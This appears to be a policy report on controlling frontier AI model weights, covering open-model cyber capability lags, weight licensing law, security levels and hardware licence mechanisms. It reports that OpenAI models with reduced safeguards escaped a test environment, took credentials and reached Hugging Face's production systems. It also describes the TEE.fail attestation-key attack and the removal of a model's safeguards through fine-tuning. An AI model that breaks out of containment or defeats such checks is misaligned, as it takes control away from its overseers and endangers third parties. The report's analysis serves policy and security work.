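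Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, but CAISI independently found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model at cyber tasks. Anthropic's figures are hard to compare with those from the government's July test. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, while the strongest closed models solved nearly half the tasks on average in the government's. Either the two teams ran the benchmark differently, or newer closed models were already well ahead of Mythos Preview.

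Other testers found a larger gap. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to, so a high score may sometimes reflect recall more than skill.

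Open models came closer to closed ones in two commercial tests. The testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on two simulated networks. Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to the Russian-language site The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In November the security firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in web applications, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most, at 93% per run. The closed competitors were models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. OpenAI's GPT-6 models were already ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result does not show that DeepSeek is at the frontier.

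Frontier models have also improved since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Several groups have converted results like these into a time lag by measuring how old closed models were when an open model matched them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does this with a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI.

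| Source | Open models | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| The Straits Times, citing CAISI's parent agency | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The longer of its two recent estimates came from simulated networks, which it regards as weaker evidence than its 70 shorter tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

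### How long a restriction can matter

Restricting a closed model keeps a capability from outsiders only until someone publishes a model that has it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on one demanding benchmark less than five months later. If the same lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos 5, released on 9 June, an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. People could then download an equivalent model for most of the duration of a licence requirement that lasted for years.

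However, nobody can know the lag in advance, because it can be measured only when the open model catches up. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this makes it unclear which date a measured gap belongs to. AISI likewise warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The delay, which AISI calls preparation time, is useful if defenders act during it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. However, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. The June order was counterproductive in one respect, because it took Mythos 5 away from approved defenders for two weeks or more while the developers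 of open models kept working.

A policy of restricting the newest models could still preserve a lead of several months, even though each capability eventually spreads. It would be more useful if it also slowed developers trying to catch up. The September advisory on distillation alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5. If so, Moonshot put some of a closed model's capability into weights anyone could download. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3, so its answers probably explain a small part of K3's ability.

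### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens.

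A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, as did a three-judge appeals panel in 1999. The panel held that source code can be a way for programmers to exchange ideas. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to answer to a court. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge had upheld a ban on exporting a disk of encryption code that was already printed in a freely exportable book. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

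In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Weights look more like object code than source code, and nobody learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. The best reply is that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them is one way developers share their results. Courts have also accepted that code can be both functional and expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court allowed restrictions on what a program does as long as they were not aimed at its ideas and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A narrow control on weights with a proven, dangerous capability would have a good chance of surviving under that approach, even if weights counted as speech.

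In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out the classic ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and justify a ban. Later cases relaxed the last requirement for some ordinary licences, but officials still need definite standards to apply. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing of model releases if the procedure is sound.

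A letter like the one Commerce sent in June would do badly on these criteria if it were used to stop an American developer from publishing its weights. The June letter gave no standard for approval and no deadline for officials to decide. The 2018 export statute also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim.

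Research papers have much stronger legal protection than weights. Mark and Scher think a scheme for classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government may therefore find it easier to stop a company publishing a model's weights than to stop its scientists explaining how they built the model.

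Foreign developers publishing abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive what they publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. A ban on downloading GLM-5.3 might raise a similar issue, if weights count as speech.

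### Controls before and after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. The most obvious point is the supply of training chips. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule allows case-by-case sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to National Law Review, one condition is that cloud companies commit not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. This commitment would seem to rule out publishing the weights, but it would be hard to enforce in China and would not cover models trained on other chips.

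Most users of Kimi K3 would have to rent the hardware to run it, and a cloud company could watch for misuse. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy would take up more than a terabyte of memory. Last year the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios. Such a rule would not affect hosts in other countries, and smaller models, which need less hardware, are also becoming dangerous. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

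The main argument against restricting open weights is that it moves the risk elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) predicts that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Many poorer countries cannot train a frontier model, and open weights are one of the few ways they can run advanced AI themselves. Gomes would rather build checks into the chips, so that people could share weights widely while the hardware verified how they were used. But older chips without those checks would remain in use for years.

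Gomes's evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that controls make matters worse overall. American prosecutors uncovered a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year. A survey found that 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither figure measures how much dangerous use the restrictions prevented. Gomes also points out that researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. That is a weakness, but OpenAI could change or close the service.

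The argument is more convincing about ordinary foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one hedge for countries that might lose access to American ones, and the June order showed that access could end within hours. According to National Law Review, Chinese models already accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to models. Low prices probably explain much of that share. Still, if a government cuts off a foreign hospital's hosted model, the hospital has a good reason to install one that nobody can switch off or monitor.

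## What the licensor can still control after a transfer

A licensor, meaning the developer or government that permitted a transfer, usually keeps some legal power over the recipient. Its technical control over the model depends mostly on whose machines the model runs on. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June because it ran the servers. If a French company had held a copy of the weights, Commerce could have stopped Anthropic from sending updates and sought penalties for any breach of a licence, but the model would have kept running.

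### Four places a model can run

The table shows what the licensor can usually control in each arrangement. A contract can change several entries, especially for a model in the recipient's cloud.

| Arrangement | Who can see use | Who can stop it | Who can update safeguards | Who can recover the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider | The provider, at once | The provider, at any time | Nobody needs to, because the recipient never had it |
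| Model in the recipient's cloud | The recipient, and the provider or cloud company if the contract allows | The provider or cloud company, by ending the service | The provider, sometimes only with the recipient's agreement | The cloud company can delete its copy |
| Weights on the recipient's own machines | The recipient | The recipient, unless a court orders it to stop | The recipient, if it installs what the provider sends | Nobody can be sure that every copy has gone |
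| Sealed classified network | The recipient, and any outsider it clears | The recipient | The recipient, once someone carries the files in | Only the recipient |

A provider that hosts a model can see how people use it and respond to misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered some users had worked with Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used its findings to strengthen the safeguards. It would probably never have known if those users had been running the weights on their own hardware.

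Providers sometimes deliberately remove safeguards from models they host. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that in April OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted public bodies, from federal agencies down to local offices, giving them versions of its models with fewer guardrails. As long as OpenAI hosts those versions, it can watch for misuse and close an account, so it keeps more control than if it had handed over the weights of a fully filtered model.

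When a model is deployed in the recipient's cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs it inside the customer's private account. The customer cannot normally download the weights, but the developer may see little of what the customer does. Amazon has advertised its Bedrock service partly on the promise that developers do not see customers' prompts. The licensor can still cut the customer off. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access when its direct customers did. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the duty to comply fell on Anthropic as the supplier, not on the platforms. It is probably harder for the licensor to alter a deployed model without the customer's knowledge, as the government's decision to drop its claim about Claude Gov suggests.

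Once the weights are on the recipient's own machines, the licensor has to rely on promises, audits and penalties. A recipient can show an inspector that it has deleted one copy, but it cannot prove that it never made another. A sealed network makes secret copying less likely, but it does not help the licensor see or stop what the recipient does inside it.

Whoever runs the weights also has to keep the model contained. In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski point to OpenAI's decision to disable the safeguards and to its inadequate isolation, and reject the description of the models as having gone rogue. A less experienced recipient could easily misjudge its own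 environment too, and the licensor might learn of it only from the victim.

### Guarding the copies

A recipient can keep every promise it made and still have its copy of the model stolen. On the five-level scale from RAND and Irregular, a system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of the corresponding strength.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
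| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | About ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

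A security level (SL) describes the protection around one copy of the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes a list of attacks, taken from the RAND report, and one of them is going after "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". An authorised transfer of weights creates another copy, so a thief who cannot break into the developer can try the recipient instead. If a developer at SL4 licenses its weights to a company at SL2, the weights are, for practical purposes, protected at SL2.

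In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what the top security level, SL5, would require. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical track has about 100 members from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The standard is a voluntary draft that adds to the US government's general catalogue of security controls and, as updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. It concentrates on buildings, chips and staff because these take years to arrange. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

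The design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth protects the weights even if an intruder gets past every other defence. With a limit of one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows have to carry it on encrypted drives.

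The standard's rules for the building are much like an intelligence agency's. It bans wireless devices, requires shielding against stray electronic signals and allows windows only where safety codes demand them. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against the most capable states. If not, training a model across several sites may be infeasible.

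A sealed network of this kind cannot serve customers over the internet, so a developer that sold hosted access to the same model would need another copy outside the network, with weaker protection than SL5. SL5 is therefore a plan for models that a developer keeps to itself or places on another sealed network. The task force mainly has in mind a developer close to automating AI research, which might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

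RAND extended its security scale to know-how in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five strengths of attacker as the original scale. ISL1 and ISL2 build on ordinary company security. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate compartments for different research areas and checks for risky insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Organisations have to judge which insights justify these measures.

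A licensor has the least control over know-how after a transfer, because an engineer can hand back documents but cannot forget a training method.

### What developers and the EU have committed to

The clearest comparisons between developers' plans and RAND's scale date from 2025. Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 should stop a lone professional, but not a criminal syndicate or an insider. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

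Anthropic aimed higher with its ASL-3 security standard, which it began applying in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers outside government, which puts its goal near SL3. It included a bandwidth limit similar in purpose to the one in the SL5 draft, but it was not meant to stop a determined state or the most sophisticated insiders.

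These statements describe goals and do not show that any developer would have withstood the attack in question. Models have also become much more valuable to steal since then. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says current best practice falls short of SL5 and predicts that developers on their present path will automate AI research before they reach it. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though this does not commit either company to following it. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

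Nevo gives two reasons why developers underinvest in security. A stolen or sabotaged model may harm the public far more than it harms the company's profits, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that do not. Both reasons also apply to an authorised recipient. A company that licenses weights has even less reason to protect them, because it did not pay to train the model.

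The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how providers can meet this duty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused.

The code asks each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. An earlier draft would have required at least SL3, but the final version lets companies set their own goal as long as it covers those attackers. The code also lists measures such as keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypting the files in storage and in transit, and restricting physical access. Companies may use other measures that meet the same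 objectives. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it exempts any model weaker than one that people can already download.

### Whether the duties follow the weights

The EU code's security measures probably still apply to a developer that licenses its weights to one customer, since the developer has neither published nor deleted them. A careful developer would add the customer's site to its register of where the weights are stored. But the customer has not signed the code, so the developer can pass on the measures only through its contract. California's law on frontier AI also places its security duties on developers. The AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, was unusual in making the security of the recipient's facility a condition of the transfer.

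The US government may regain some influence over recipients' data centres through its purchasing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers preliminary security guidance. If agencies write the final version into their contracts, companies that work for the government would have to follow it, but a foreign bank holding licensed weights could ignore it.

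The best-documented transfer of a leading developer's weights to a government user involved Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other national laboratories. In May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By August Venado was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The planned uses included research on ageing plutonium and on guardrails against biological threats.

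The weights are probably safer from theft at Los Alamos than they were at OpenAI, because a thief would have to get into a closed network at a guarded nuclear laboratory. But this protection comes from the government's rules for its own secrets, which would apply whether or not OpenAI had asked for them, and has little to do with the EU code or OpenAI's own policies.

The closed network also prevents OpenAI from remotely monitoring every prompt or shutting the model down. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses. They can object to a project if the laboratory tells them about it. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor the Vox article mentions a date for returning the weights or a way for OpenAI to withdraw them.

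OpenAI has some commercial influence over the laboratory while its models keep improving and the government has no equally good supplier. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". If the laboratory wants something better than o3, it needs another delivery, which OpenAI could refuse or attach conditions to. This influence does not affect what the laboratory does with the copy it already has.

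The case has limited significance because the public could already use o3 through OpenAI's own service. The laboratory gained privacy and independence more than a new capability. The same arrangement would matter more for the weights of a restricted model such as Mythos 5, because it would give the recipient a capability that the public lacked and that the developer could neither monitor nor withdraw.

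An SL5 facility would leave the licensor in the same position. The organisation that holds the weights decides which models the standard covers, and its own chief security officer can approve the building. A defence ministry could follow all 43 controls and still use the model for something the developer had forbidden. The controls are meant to enforce the holder's decisions against thieves and disloyal staff, whatever those decisions are.

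### Conditions built into hardware

Licensors might keep more control if a model could run only on hardware that enforces the licence terms. The main proposals are chips that need a renewable licence, encrypted weights that decrypt only on approved machines, and sealed modules that keep the weights inside. Only the encrypted weights are even partly available today.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss chips that operate only while they have a valid licence. One way to build this would work as follows:

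1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a way to recognise the licensor's digital signature.
2. The licensor signs a file that allows a named chip to perform a certain amount of computation.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its operations as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until someone loads a new licence.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need an allowance of about 2.6 × 10^21 operations to run continuously for 30 days. Another counter that can only increase would stop the owner from loading the same licence twice. The chip does not have to contact anyone, so a courier could bring each month's licence to a sealed network.

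By itself, this controls only the chip. If the recipient can copy the weights to ordinary chips, they can keep running the model after the expiry date. To prevent that, the licensor would also have to encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware could decrypt them.

Remote attestation would let the licensor check that hardware before sending the key that decrypts the weights. The chip measures the software it starts with and signs the result using a secret key built into the hardware. If the signature and the software are right, the licensor sends the decryption key. The chip then keeps the decrypted weights in protected memory, where the owner's other software cannot read them. Engineers call this confidential computing. The licensor could make the decryption key expire and require a new check before replacing it.

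Cloud companies already sell versions of confidential computing, mainly to protect customers' data from the cloud company itself. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips fall short of what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on a separate processor in the host computer. Vendors also do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks, which a recipient with the chips in its own building would have plenty of opportunity to attempt. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights.

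In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix exploited this physical weakness with TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's system. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look approved, receive the decryption key and copy the weights. Confidential computing may therefore stop a careless employee or a remote hacker, but it is weak protection against a recipient that intends to cheat.

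A sealed module would keep the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware that outputs only the model's answers. Banks protect cryptographic keys with small devices that work on a similar principle. A frontier model is harder to protect this way because its weights can take up a terabyte or more, and the module would also need enough computing power and cooling to run the model.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists which security work mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. Their project for the module is still to "design and build" one, which suggests it is far off.

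Governments are also interested in chips whose location can be verified. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This could help show that a company has not diverted its chips to another country. The chip must be able to reach the server, so the method would not work on a sealed network.

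Tamper-proofing is the main unsolved problem for nearly all of these ideas. O'Gara and colleagues want hardware that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, without revealing the owner's private data. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, support using chip licences and locked models to help pause dangerous AI development, but accept that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy. Chipmakers also need years to add new security features.

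Even perfect hardware would give the licensor little information about how the recipient used the model. A chip can count operations, but it cannot easily distinguish a hacking model that is testing the owner's network from one that is attacking someone else's. Expiring licences would let the licensor limit how long misuse continued after discovering it, but the licensor would still depend on inspectors, whistle-blowers or victims to discover it.

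### Allies and the off switch

In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning or contractual remedy. Some had built it into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries now depend on revocable access for their national security. Frontier models increasingly help to defend hospitals, banks and power networks. Almost every country apart from the United States and China gets these models from foreign companies, whose governments can cut off access in days. Attackers can keep using open models or stolen accounts after a cutoff, so a country could face AI-assisted attacks when its defenders have lost their best tools.

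A government can also use the threat of revocation in negotiations, and if it can restore access selectively, it can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership on AI. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, concludes that the June order showed AI access to be a "foreign policy lever" that Washington can use on its own.

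Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison explains why a promise of access from a close ally may not be enough. It is less helpful as a guide to what allies can do, because they could afford to build satellites but most cannot train a frontier model.

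The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by one index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A new national data centre may therefore only change which American supplier a country depends on.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on facilities to *run* models, which could use open or licensed weights. A state should also store its own copies of any open model it relies on, in case Beijing or Washington later restricts access to new versions. They think a weaker local model would be good enough for much routine defensive work, such as sorting through security logs or reviewing code, but not equal to the best tools an attacker might have.

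An ally can be sure of keeping a licensed model only if it has the weights and can run them without permission. To give the ally that certainty, the developer would have to give up the control it keeps under hosted access. Hardware licences would restore some of that control, but they would also let a foreign government switch off machines that the ally had bought and installed on its own territory.

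Someone who depends on a hosted model could lose access altogether. The provider can also update the model's safeguards at any time, which can make it less useful to an honest customer during an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open models to continue, CBS News reports.

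A licensor can answer that hosted access is why so many foreigners can use a frontier model. If Washington could never withdraw a model, it would probably let fewer people use it. BIS made a similar argument for controlling weights while leaving hosted services open. The power to revoke access can also protect allies, because a foreign criminal who gets past Fable 5's filters might attack a French hospital as easily as an American one.

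Developers also have a commercial reason to keep foreign customers connected, since a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that the June order overrode it. The order named only two models, and Fable 5 returned after 19 days, which offers allies some reassurance. But on 12 June, allies could not have known that the order would stay limited to those two models or that Fable 5 would return so soon.

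The licensor's reply justifies having an off switch, but not using one without published criteria, notice or exemptions for allied hospitals and cyber defenders. Governments could agree in advance which findings would allow a suspension, how much warning essential users would get, and which older model would stay available. Such an agreement would be useful even though a later American administration could break it.

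Offline chip licences could make the promise harder to break. If an ally's chips already held a licence for the next six months, the licensor could not cancel it remotely. The ally would have that time to find a replacement, but the licensor would have to accept up to six months of misuse if it had trusted the wrong government. A shorter licence would reduce the licensor's risk but give the ally less time. Once someone has built chips that can reliably enforce these licences, the two sides could agree on different lengths for different models, perhaps a year for an ordinary coding model and a few weeks for one like Mythos 5.

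## Which rules still bind a government user

Most AI-specific rules do not apply to a government agency that uses a frontier model lawfully. They mainly govern the companies that build or export models, and several exempt military, intelligence or other official use. The agency must still obey constitutional law, surveillance statutes, the law of armed conflict and its own department's policies, but government officials do much of the enforcing. A developer can add limits by contract, but in 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of its supply chain after the company insisted on two such limits.

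### Export law

When a developer gives an agency in Virginia access to a model, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything, so there is no export to license. For agencies working abroad, a licence exception in the export regulations called GOV lets a company send most controlled items to a US agency for official use, or on the agency's behalf under conditions such as a contract. The military-intelligence provision behind the June 2026 letters preserves this exception for US agencies.

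GOV also covers certain allied governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The exception is narrower for them because it excludes a long list of sensitive items and, apart from embassies and similar missions, covers only official use on the ally's own territory. Few model transfers need the exception at present, because no entry on the control list names model weights.

If a foreign government needs a licence, BIS can set conditions on how the government uses the item and whether it may pass the item on. BIS can fine a company that breaks such conditions, but its main sanction against a foreign ministry is to refuse the next licence. BIS has no comparable role for American agencies, and does not review how the NSA intends to use a model.

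### Exemptions in American statutes

The main federal law against computer intrusion does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American police and intelligence agencies. An intelligence officer who uses an unfiltered model to break into a foreign network therefore does not violate that law if someone with the power to authorise the operation has done so.

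*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has provisions on both theft and government use. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The bill separately defines "catastrophic risk" to exclude "Lawful activity of the federal government".

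SB 53 requires little in cases of either theft or federal use, although it appears stricter about theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and used them quietly for years, the theft clause would not require a report, because nobody would have been hurt.

SB 53 treats a thief and a federal government user differently once the harm is very large. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer must report such harm if a thief's use of the model causes it, but the same harm does not count as a catastrophic risk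 if lawful federal activity causes it.

The exclusion does not cover state police, foreign governments or unlawful federal activity, and it does not affect a separate clause on loss of control. If a model run by a federal agency escapes control and injures someone, the developer still has to report the incident, though it might never learn of it if the model runs on a sealed network.

Even without the exclusion, SB 53 would put no duties on federal agencies that only buy a model, because it regulates developers and the Constitution generally bars states from regulating federal operations. The exclusion mainly spares the largest developers from having to plan for harm from lawful federal use in the safety frameworks they must publish. It may also weaken protection for whistle-blowers. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* explains that SB 53 protects certain employees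 who disclose either a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. An engineer worried about a lawful military use would struggle to rely on the first ground.

California law requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions, even if it supplies the model only to the government. The developer can remove details to protect national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

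New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has the same exclusion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to Gluck, the two laws define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents identically. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It has no whistle-blower protections.

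The amendments also weakened New York's rule on theft. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been injured. That was a better rule, because a report is most useful while officials can still respond.

### Europe's exclusions

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. According to the Act's introductory text, if an army's system is later used for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use, and a system sold for both purposes is covered from the start. Police forces therefore have to follow the Act's restrictions on live facial recognition in public places, which national authorities enforce.

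The exclusion refers to AI *systems*, meaning products built with a model. The Act's duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose *models* are separate, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. So a company that sells a model across Europe keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. It is less clear whether those duties would apply to a model the company trained for the ministry alone.

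The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 provides that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This understanding adds little that a court could enforce, since it mostly refers to obligations governments already have.

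Courts can enforce some of those older obligations. European intelligence agencies remain subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's system lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval. The same reasoning should apply if an agency uses a frontier model to search the intercepted messages.

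### The older law that still applies

The main rules that bind an American agency were mostly written without frontier models in mind.

| Rule | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches, including many without a warrant | Judges, when they issue a warrant or hear a challenge |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence | A special court that sits in secret, and congressional committees |
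| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans | Agency lawyers, inspectors general and the attorney general |
| Law of armed conflict | Attacks on civilians, and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm | Commanders and military courts |
| Legal review of new weapons | Weapons that break international law by their nature | Military lawyers |
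| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Developing or holding these weapons | Other member states, with international inspectors for chemical weapons only |

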